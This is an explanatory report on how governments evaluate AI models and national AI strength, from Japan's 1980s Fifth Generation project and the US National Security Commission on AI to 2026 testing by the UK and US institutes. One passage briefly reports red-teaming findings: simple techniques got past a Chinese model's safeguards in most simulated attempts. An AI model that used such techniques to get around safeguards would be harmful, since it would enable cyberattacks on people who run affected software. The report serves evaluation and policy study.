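# Government programmes that evaluate AI capability, and the rivalry behind them

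## What governments measure when they assess AI, and why

Governments assess AI in two ways. They test particular AI models, mostly the large language models that run chatbots and coding assistants, and they hold inquiries into how strong their country is in AI as a whole. The inquiries came first. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project prompted other countries to review their own research. State bodies that test models are much newer. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023.

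Governments assess AI to find dangers early and to learn where they stand against rivals. One test can serve both aims, so a published result often doesn't show why a government wanted the test.

The basic tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as write software, find security flaws or answer scientific questions. It measures whether a model is able to write an attack program, for example, even if the model would normally refuse. Other tests measure how a model tends to behave. Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations that adopt AI use them to see which tasks it could take over, according to earlier work cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro et al., 2025). Governments also use them to compare countries, which neither of those purposes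 requires.

### Three forms of official assessment

Hazard testing assesses whether a model could cause or assist serious harm. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model receives a software vulnerability and has to build a complete working attack on it. A high score indicates a risk to anyone who runs the software.

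Comparative testing measures how one country's models perform against another's. In September 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 sets of tasks and concluded that the Chinese models lagged. The two forms of testing differ in the question they are meant to answer but hardly in their method, since the Kimi K3 testers also plotted that model's score beside those of other models.

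A national review is an official inquiry into a country's AI strength, usually measured against named rivals. It relies more on hearings, documents and expert advice than on tests of models. The US National Security Commission on AI, which sat from 2018 to 2021, conducted a full-scale review. In a smaller one, from April to November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also assessed whether American strategy leaves companies with a cheap and capable domestic alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which co-led the inquiry, lists its sources as company documents, briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, classified briefings,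 and closed-door meetings with agencies and researchers.

Government bodies that assess AI differ in size and purpose. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts the annual allocation of the American body, CAISI, at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led Chinese project to test models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which writes common guidance on method, has ten members, including the British and American bodies.

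| Body | Country | Founded | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | United States | 2018 (closed 2021) | National review of American AI strength |
| AISI | United Kingdom | 2023 | Hazard testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date |
| CAISI | United States | 2023 | Hazard testing and comparative testing |
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the European Union | 2024 | Shared methods of evaluation |
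| State-led safety benchmark | China | Under construction in July 2026 | Safety tests for large models |

### Benchmarks, and who can get at a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, has 285 hard computer-security puzzles, and a model's score is the share it solves.

An automated evaluation may produce a single percentage, but running one takes considerable judgement. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual order of work. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and which ability they want to measure. They then choose suitable benchmarks, set the instructions and the amount of computation each model gets, run the tasks and score the answers. Before the final run, they adjust the settings to bring out what the model can do. This step is called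 elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look weaker than it is. To keep this tuning from inflating the results, the network advises evaluators to tune on one part of the questions and report scores only from a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the items.

Elicitation matters especially when comparing models from different countries. If an evaluator spends a month finding the best settings for a domestic model and an afternoon on a rival country's, the measured gap will partly reflect that difference in effort.

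Evaluators call a benchmark saturated once every strong model scores near the top, because it can no longer separate them. In a May 2026 comparison by CAISI, four models scored between 93% and 96% on a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, so the results give almost no indication of which is better. Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that a model whose training data included the questions may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. Evaluators address this with held-out benchmarks, which their makers keep private. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes the same approach in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which tests volunteers' models on hidden data in fields such as genomics.

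The measured gap between two models can depend on whether the test is public or private. In the May 2026 comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 7 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark. It trailed by 34 points on PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but so could the tasks, because PortBench tests another kind of programming and gives stronger models more room to score higher.

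An evaluator first needs access to the model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, defines a model's weights as the learned parameters that determine how it processes information. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign government can test them without asking the developer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI evaluated it the same month. A tester can rerun an open-weight model as often as it likes, on hardware it chooses, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

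An unreleased model sits on its developer's computers, so a government that wants to test it before release needs the company to cooperate. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements for such pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers cannot get. A presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. A legislature could remove the legal need for developers' consent, and American lawmakers have already proposed compulsory testing before release.

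Some models fall between these cases because a company sells access to them but keeps the weights. A government can use them as any customer does, with the safeguards on.

A government may see its own companies' unreleased models, by agreement, but it sees its rivals' work only when they publish it. When CAISI charts how far Chinese developers trail American ones, it therefore compares the best publicly released models on each side. The gap between the best models in existence could be larger or smaller.

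### Four motives

Officials find warning of danger the easiest motive to explain. If a model can build attacks on software by itself, the people who maintain that software need to know, ideally before attackers find out.

Governments also want to know how they compare with rivals. CAISI's instructions include assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition. The pre-release agreements of May 2026 also list understanding that competition as one of their purposes, although the models they cover are American.

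Test results can supply evidence for other policies. The plainest case is procurement. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, lists informing decisions about what AI to buy among the uses of good evaluation. Export controls are harder to connect to a score, because a supporter of limits on chip sales to China can cite a wide gap in AI capability as a sign that the limits work and a narrow gap as a reason to tighten them. Measuring the gap may therefore do less to settle the argument than either side expects.

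The remaining motive is influence over companies and other states. A body that examines models before release learns about their developers and can ask them to make changes. Governments also want a say in how other countries test AI. CAISI (2026) stated that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, alongside sound measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that Britain had become the network's coordinator two months earlier. Greenberg reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked of uniting nations on evaluation so that "we'll lead from the front".

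A single result can serve all of these motives. On September 17, 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. This was a useful warning, and other researchers soon added to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They published through Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Zhipu.

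Two months later the House committees cited both pieces of work as evidence of where China stood relative to the United States. They wrote that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They recommended building an American alternative and penalising developers who extract capabilities from American models. They also put pressure on companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, described the committees' document as a caution to American firms against using Chinese open-weight models.

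The government's finding supported only part of that claim. CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 among open-weight models, a group that excludes the leading American models. The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, an American frontier model, came from its developer, Anthropic. The committees themselves said Mythos Preview was five months old, which is close to six. The larger change was that anyone could download Zhipu's model, whereas Anthropic had restricted its own to selected users.

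### Four questions to ask of an assessment

Four questions help show how much rivalry shaped an assessment: what prompted the programme, who is tested against whom, who chose the tests, and who decides what is published. Arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, could introduce bias at each of these points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it in 2025 when he presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI "dominates". Strong language at a launch does not prove that the testing was bad, so the bias is a hypothesis to check in each case.

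If rivalry drives a government to create an evaluation programme, it will act when a competitor announces a success, whether or not anyone has seen a new danger. Rivalry can also put pressure on the findings in either direction, because officials who want money have reason to make the rival look strong, while those who want credit for existing policy have reason to make it look weak.

Rivalry could also skew the choice of which models to test, though less visibly. In a contest between two countries, the home models become the standard for comparison and get little scrutiny themselves. A fault that American and Chinese models share would show up as a tie. Models from third countries may not be tested at all.

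Whoever picks the benchmarks can favour one side without falsifying any scores, and companies face this temptation as well as governments. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about level with American models released two months before, while on CAISI's wider set it looked about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its set in advance, which prevents evaluators from dropping tests whose results they dislike but does not show that the set was fair to begin with.

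Publication is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because there are good reasons for secrecy. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and details of how to get around safeguards. Rivalry adds a vaguer reason for secrecy, since any result might help the other side. It could also lead a government to publish its rivals' failings and keep its own companies' private. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. Yet the assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was published in September.

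At least one result counts against the hypothesis because it embarrasses the government's own side. In May 2026 CAISI, still under Lutnick's direction, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

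## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the reviews it provoked, 1981–1993

The forecasts that Western governments made about Japan in the 1980s are easier to judge than today's forecasts about Chinese AI. The Japanese project that alarmed those governments closed in 1993, while it will take years to find out whether the forecasts about China are right.

### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) unveiled its plan for a fifth generation of computers at a conference in October 1981. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, the project would run alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. By the usual count, the first four generations used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Fifth-generation machines would draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

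Work began in 1982 at the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which MITI set up with Japanese computer companies. The plan allowed three years for initial research, four for building subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The project cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who visited ICOT in 1982, reported in *The fifth generation project* that Japan wanted to refute the accusation that it exploited foreign knowledge and contributed none of its own. ICOT would therefore share its results with researchers abroad.

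ICOT based its machines on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer tries to prove a statement from them. If the program states that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and includes a rule defining grandmothers, the machine can work out that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Engineers measured speed by the number of these steps, called logical inferences, that a machine could perform per second. A typical workstation performed about 100,000. The planners wanted a prototype that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion, and they hoped to reach that speed by having many processors work on a problem at once.

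Some people in the field doubted the timetable. One American objection, from August 1982, was that the plan required researchers to solve fundamental conceptual problems of AI on schedule.

### Britain copies the method

Japan had invited Britain to take part, and a British mission of academics, civil servants and business people attended the 1981 conference. The mission concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach than to join the project. The government then formed a committee under John Alvey, the head of research and development at British Telecom. The committee reported in October 1982, only a year after the conference (Alvey, 1983, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*). This was a national review, like the US commission of 2018–2021, but it led directly to a research programme.

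The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) puts the government's share at £200 million and industry's at £150 million. The money covered chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems (programs that reason from stored expertise) and the ways people interact with computers, so AI was only one part of the programme.

Other governments responded too. The European Commission set up a joint research programme called ESPRIT. Canada's science ministry received a report, *Fifth Generation Computing 1984*, by Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, based on a two-week visit to Japan in autumn 1984.

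Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* says that the government delegations left the 1981 conference believing that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. They had reason to take the research system seriously, since Japanese companies had already done very well in cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, but their forecast about computers depended on a machine that had not yet been built.

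### The American response

The best-known American warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that the United States would fall behind unless it organised an effort like Japan's. The book also predicted that knowledge engineering, Feigenbaum's field, would dominate computing by the 1990s. In June 1983 Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) reprints his warning that the failure of the American computer industry would be "a mortal economic wound".

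Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, were less worried. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted a large increase in research money and raised the idea with DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was unveiling its plans. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Cooper thought that the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation and that their project posed no major threat. But the project gave DARPA a rationale and "a potent political lever" for raising money. The book relies partly on interviews from the 1990s, when the project had already disappointed many people, so Cooper may have remembered being calmer than he was.

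But the drafts of the American plan support that account. In September 1982 Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million and justified it by competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and noted that they had overtaken American memory-chip makers within a decade. Cooper wanted clearer military uses, and in Kahn's draft of May 1983 the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. But Kahn kept a technical goal much like ICOT's: logic machines that would make 100 million inferences a second by 1990.

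DARPA completed its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. The executive summary justifies the work by the need to hold out against larger enemy forces, and doesn't mention Japan. It proposes an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help command a carrier battle group. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. If the planners could change rivals and keep their main technical aims, the rivalry probably helped them win support for the programme more than it influenced what they planned to build.

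Some of the alarm was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies about the Japanese plan. Partly in response, eighteen industry leaders met in Florida in early 1982 and formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. It invested $300 million in its first eight years.

DARPA also wanted outside endorsement, so it paid for a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. One of DARPA's own programme managers served as executive secretary. According to the task force's minutes, its purpose was to find military uses for a new class of computers, which is a different task from assessing how good the Japanese machines were.

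### How the American panels compared the two countries

A separate programme made the comparison. George Gamota, a physicist who had overseen research at the Pentagon, thought that officials knew a good deal about foreign weapons but little about foreign technology. He writes in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context* that, before a programme existed, a president would agree to cooperate with some country and the White House would then ask every agency what it knew. Officials answered on the spot, sometimes from memory, and forgot about it until the next request.

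The Commerce Department took up Gamota's proposal in late 1982, and the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported it. Procurement took so long that nearly half of the original backers had left before it ended. The Japanese Technology Evaluation program, first called JTECH and later JTEC, produced its first computer science study in 1984.

JTEC needed a federal agency to pay for each study, so the sponsors' interests largely determined which technologies it examined. It then appointed a panel of specialists, led by someone with a broad knowledge of the technology. They came from universities and from companies such as IBM, Apple and AT&T Bell Labs, and each spent perhaps four to six weeks on the work. They could read many Japanese ministry reports in English. The panel, which included at least one Japanese speaker, then visited laboratories in Japan.

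Each panellist wrote a signed chapter, comparing Japanese work with American programmes wherever possible. The chair drew up a chart that rated Japan's current capability and its rate of change. JTEC sent the drafts to reviewers in both countries, including the Japanese experts. If a reviewer and an author couldn't agree, the author's statement stayed and the reviewer's objection went into a footnote.

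Some critics called the charts simplistic. Gamota accepted that people could misuse them, but thought that experts who wouldn't summarise their findings for lay readers would have no influence. Ratings of change are also harder to defend than ratings of the present. The National Academies' *Japan's Growing Technological Capability* (1992) explains that an assessor judging future capability has to consider research potential and the infrastructure for development as well as existing products.

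JTEC told panellists to avoid broader political and economic questions because they might lack experience or have strong biases. That rule was difficult to keep, since JTEC's programme summary lists one aim of the studies as judging how Japanese research would affect American competitiveness over the next 10 to 15 years. Some panellists also worked for companies that competed with their hosts. Both the visits and review by the Japanese side gave some protection against an unfair account. Gamota recalls two senior experts who were reluctant to join because they thought they already knew the situation, but who changed their minds completely after visiting Japan.

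The visitors also found Japanese laboratories surprisingly open and were rarely refused. The hardest visits to arrange were to the Japanese subsidiaries of American companies. American ignorance of Japanese research before JTEC was therefore due more to inattention than to secrecy. Japan had been studying American technology for years, with far more funding.

Gamota later combined the panels' findings into a summary of Japan's position in each field. These are the ratings for computing:

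| Field | Strong | Competitive | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | Memory chips | Logic chips | Microprocessors |
| Computers | Laptop components | Supercomputer hardware | Workstations and personal computers |
| Software | Software factories | Software engineering | Research and products |
| Machine translation | Products | Research and development | European languages |

The weaknesses in microprocessors and workstations mattered because ICOT's specialised machines had to compete with fast, general-purpose ones. The panels were less accurate about where the competition was heading. Gamota found in their reports a common belief that Japan would dominate more and more high-technology markets if current trends continued, but in the 1990s American companies led in personal-computer software and the internet.

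### Feigenbaum's panel returns to Japan

Ten years after warning about the Fifth Generation, Feigenbaum chaired the JTEC panel on knowledge-based systems, sponsored by NSF and DARPA (then called ARPA). The panel visited 19 sites in March 1992, sent its draft report to the hosts and published the final version in May 1993, according to the official record of Feigenbaum's *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (1993). The book edition, *Advanced Software Applications in Japan*, includes the panel's questionnaire and site reports, and covers ICOT's progress separately from the use of expert systems in business.

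The panel found Japanese strength in business. Feigenbaum told a scientific meeting in February 1994 that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and made them central to their industrial operations. One of them, Sekisui, was saving about $8 million a year by its own estimate. The Stanford University News Service quoted Feigenbaum as saying that companies in Japan adopted the technology "without endless analysis and discussion". Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, was not a neutral judge of their value, but the panel had seen them at work. Their use showed that Japan was good at applying a known technique, whereas the warnings of 1983 had been about a new kind of computer.

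JTEC had already followed the Fifth Generation project for several years. Its 1987 study of advanced computing dealt almost exclusively with the project, and a 1990 study reviewed the project's successes and failures. Gamota wrote that many people considered the project a disappointment. He agreed that it had missed some of its goals but thought it had taught the Japanese a great deal that they would need for the next phase of advanced computing.

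### What the project delivered

ICOT built five working parallel inference machines and a programming language, KL1, to run on them. Its researchers also wrote applications, including a legal reasoning system and a theorem prover, and the institute gave its software away. *Report on ICOT*, written by a foreign evaluator, judged the institute very successful in training its researchers in logic programming and parallel processing.

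The machines failed commercially. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they overtook ICOT's specialised hardware. Logic programming was also hard to adapt to parallel computers. In the languages ICOT used, a program had to commit to one applicable rule and discard the alternatives, which removed much of the benefit of searching for a proof. MITI's announcement had emphasised AI and better ways of communicating with computers, but ICOT concentrated on the machines. After the project closed, a two-year follow-on adapted its software to run on ordinary Unix computers.

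The American programme fell short too. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman credit it with remarkable technical successes but conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped that goal and regrouped the stronger parts under the name of high-performance computing. Both countries missed the same broad goal by different routes, so it was probably out of reach for anyone in the 1980s, which would mean that neither could have won the race Feigenbaum feared on that timetable.

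### A reaction to a plan

Judging by the dates, governments almost certainly reacted to an announced plan. Alvey's committee reported, and Kahn wrote his first proposal, in the autumn of 1982, when ICOT was in its first year and had no prototype to test. The first JTECH study of computer science came two years later. Japan's record in other industries made the plan credible, but skill at making memory chips did not show that it could build a reasoning machine. A forecast about a rival had also helped to justify spending during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force.

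If ICOT had succeeded, a government that waited for a working prototype before starting its own programme might have been ten years behind. Officials therefore had good reason to look closely at Japan's plan, and they could have done so without a working machine. They could have asked whether the science was ready, as the American objector did in 1982, and considered the project's scale. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, several times what the Fifth Generation project cost over its whole life. The Alvey Programme and Strategic Computing each cost more than the project that had prompted them, although both had a broader scope.

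The programmes may still have been worthwhile. Treleaven recalls that before the 1981 conference, European companies had little contact with universities in their own country and almost none with universities in other countries. Afterwards, joint projects became the standard way for governments to fund research. Treleaven's own university, UCL, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling America's Strategic Computing programme a failure would be misleading, because there are few ways to measure a programme with such mixed aims. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens hopes that foreign criticism won't discourage Japan from risky projects.

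None of these benefits required Japan to be ahead. Governments could have paid for joint research on its merits, and Kahn believed that American computer science had been short of money since the 1970s. The Japanese plan added urgency, and it is hard to say whether legislators would have found the money without it. The urgency did not last in Britain. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that a later committee asked for another $1.5 billion to build on Alvey's work. From 1988, however, the government progressively cut the programme back.

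## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

In July 2017 China published a national strategy for artificial intelligence, with the goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan prompted a review in Washington, as Japan's had in the 1980s. This time the Americans had more evidence to assess, because China already had large AI companies and a long record of research.

### From a Chinese plan to an American law

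On January 9, 2018, a House subcommittee on emerging threats held a hearing on Chinese technology. Its chair, New York Republican Elise Stefanik, cited China's 2030 goal and rising research budget, according to the hearing record, *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (House Armed Services Committee, 2019). The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Jim Langevin, was troubled by a forecast that China could overtake the United States in total research spending by 2019, but he also wanted a strategy that did more than counter one country's activities.

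One witness, Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that Americans had invented the video recorder and Japan had competed by making it in huge numbers with few defects. A country could therefore become more competitive without inventing anything, and a count of inventions would not show it.

Later that month Stefanik wrote an opinion article for The Washington Times (2018). The heads of Apple and Google had just attended an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, and Stefanik worried that the United States wasn't hosting such an event. She called China's progress alarming, but added that "in the end, this is not about China" and that the real question was how America could keep its edge.

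In March, Stefanik introduced a bill to create a commission. Federal Times' *New bill would prepare US for artificial intelligence threat* (2018) linked the bill to officials' growing worry about China's government-led push in AI. It also quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who wanted Congress to lead a national response. Work later became the commission's vice chairman.

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, on August 13, 2018. Section 1051 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The preface to the commission's *Final Report* lists subjects that Congress assigned to it, including national competitiveness, trends in international cooperation and competition, and ways to sustain America's technological advantage. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI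 and national security* reported that the commission also had to follow foreign developments and investments in AI. Its other duties covered the workforce, ethics, shared data and the risks of military use.

Congress had thus asked for a comparison between countries before appointing any commissioners. It also assumed that the United States had an advantage, since it set a duty to sustain one.

### Members and method

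Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the chairman, had run Google and still advised its parent company, Alphabet. Inside Defense reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would serve alongside former security officials and academics.

All four companies sold computing services and stood to gain if the government bought more AI. They also employed many of the people who understood the technology, so a commission without them would have known less. JTEC had faced the same problem and sent its drafts to Japanese experts. The AI commission posted more than 700 pages of drafts for public comment.

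The Pentagon transferred $10 million from its 2019 funds to the commission, as a memo in the Department of Defense's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) shows. CAISI now receives the same sum each year. Yll Bajraktari directed the staff. Commissioners divided the work into topics such as ethics and the workforce, and relied on consultation rather than tests of AI systems. By their own count, they and the staff took part in hundreds of discussions with companies, officials, researchers and civil society groups.

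Before finishing their final report, the commissioners sent Congress proposals, some with draft legislation attached. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the record of a September 2020 hearing, shows that Stefanik and Langevin had already sponsored 11 amendments based on the commission's first set of quarterly proposals, most of them about hiring and training people who could work with AI.

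### The lawsuit over closed meetings

At first, the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked for its records and sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission could not be both a federal agency, which must release records on request, and an advisory committee, which must also hold open meetings. A federal judge disagreed, ruling in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for records and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings.

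The commission later held five public sessions, totalling about 15 hours, and released more than 2,500 pages. In the preface to the final report, the commissioners call transparency one of their two guiding principles and don't mention the lawsuit. Without the rulings, outsiders would probably have seen much less of the commission's work.

### What the commission concluded

The commission published its 756-page report on March 1, 2021, five months after the deadline given in its own papers (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the report's best-known forecast, that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change.

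The commissioners still thought the United States was ahead overall, but they called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. At the 2020 hearing, Schmidt had put the gap at a year or two, which he considered "close enough to be a serious issue". He said the commission had spent a lot of time discussing how close China was, but he gave the estimate as his own view and did not explain how he reached it.

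The commission warned that the United States risked losing the international competition for scientists. It was also concerned that American companies depended on factories in Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland, for the most advanced chips. China could not make those chips either, so this dependence was a weakness in the American position more than a Chinese strength.

The commission asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the country to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. But it believed America could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

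The commission wanted NIST to provide standards, measures and tools for judging AI systems, and the Pentagon to do more testing of its own, to establish whether American agencies could trust the AI they used. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) covers this in a chapter titled "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". CAISI did its comparative testing of DeepSeek four years later.

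### From the indicators to the forecast

Much of the argument that China could overtake the United States came from the 2018 hearing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Work also belonged to, supplied several of the figures, most of which measured resources or research activity. Schmidt added an example of deployment in 2020.

| Indicator | Evidence cited | What it left open |
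|---|---|---|
| Papers | China had published more than the United States on deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, since 2014 | How good the papers were |
| Patents | The United States led, but China's total was growing faster | How many of the patents were useful |
| Investment | China might soon spend more on research of all kinds | How much of the money went to AI |
| Talent | Chinese companies had recruited leading researchers from Silicon Valley | How many people moved the other way |
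| Computing | China had the world's two fastest supercomputers, one of them built with Chinese chips | Whether China could make the best chips for AI |
| Data | China was on course to hold about 30% of the world's data by 2030 | Whether the data would help to train AI |
| Deployment | TikTok's algorithm was perhaps ahead of American ones | Whether the skill carried over to other uses |

Scharre pointed out that the number of papers did not measure their quality. He also had better evidence: a major AI conference in 2017 had accepted about as many papers from China as from the United States, and Chinese researchers had won several prominent competitions, including one sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. These results were harder to inflate because they were decided by reviewers or contests, and they supported the claim that China was already strong.

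The prediction that China would overtake the United States also depended on papers, money and data turning into better AI systems at about the same rate in both countries, and on China's faster growth lasting after it caught up. It is easier to grow quickly from a low base, and a country that is behind can copy methods that the leader had to discover. An indicator that rises while a country catches up may therefore level off as that country nears the leader.

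The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. It described what China was able to do, without giving a probability, and it applied only if trends did not change. They did change in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If China has not overtaken the United States by 2031, the commission's defenders can say that the warning worked.

Five years later, China has not taken the lead in the most capable models. CAISI measured an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is less than the year or two Schmidt estimated. This difference doesn't show that the gap has shrunk, because Schmidt was giving an opinion about a whole field and CAISI was testing particular models.

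The commission's more modest judgement, that China was a peer in many areas and ahead in some, has held up better. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) described the two countries as closely matched in emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology. China had a clear advantage in batteries and electric vehicles, for example.

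The commission had warned officials that China was strong, but they could not use its indicators to predict when a Chinese company would release a model close to the best American ones. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who was on the House subcommittee at the time of the 2020 hearing, wrote in March 2026 that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise in 2025.

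### The premise of a race

The commissioners presented their recommendations as "a strategy for winning the AI era". Many scholars would object to that framing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a specific weapon. They do accept that there could be one in military AI.

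By that standard, the premise suits the commission's work on weapons and intelligence. It is less convincing for research and medicine, where a Chinese advance could also help Americans, though a body that sets out to win may count it as a loss. The premise also favoured the commissioners' companies, since a country that believes it is in a race has more reason to spend on AI.

At the 2020 hearing, Schmidt defended the premise by arguing that AI is a tool for producing knowledge, so a country that leads in AI will also make discoveries first in other fields. He expected China to use such a lead against American interests, and pointed out that authoritarian governments were already using AI to consolidate power. In *Final Report*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) emphasised applications, and expected whoever first put AI developments to practical use to gain an advantage.

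Both arguments depend on how long a lead lasts, because being first is less of an advantage if a rival can match a discovery within months. Schmidt also mentioned automated disinformation and terrorists with access to AI. These are serious dangers, but being ahead of China does little by itself to reduce them, and terrorists could misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

Congress bears some of the responsibility, because it had written competitiveness into the commission's duties. But the commissioners could still have tested the premise by asking, for instance, what the United States would lose if China led in a given use of AI, and in which uses a Chinese lead would not affect security.

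### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The commission closed in 2021, but Congress kept using the annual defence act to order new reviews. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. According to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, a Senate bill had proposed a nearly identical body called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

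Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the term repeatedly but never defines it, so the steering committee will have to decide what counts as approaching AGI.

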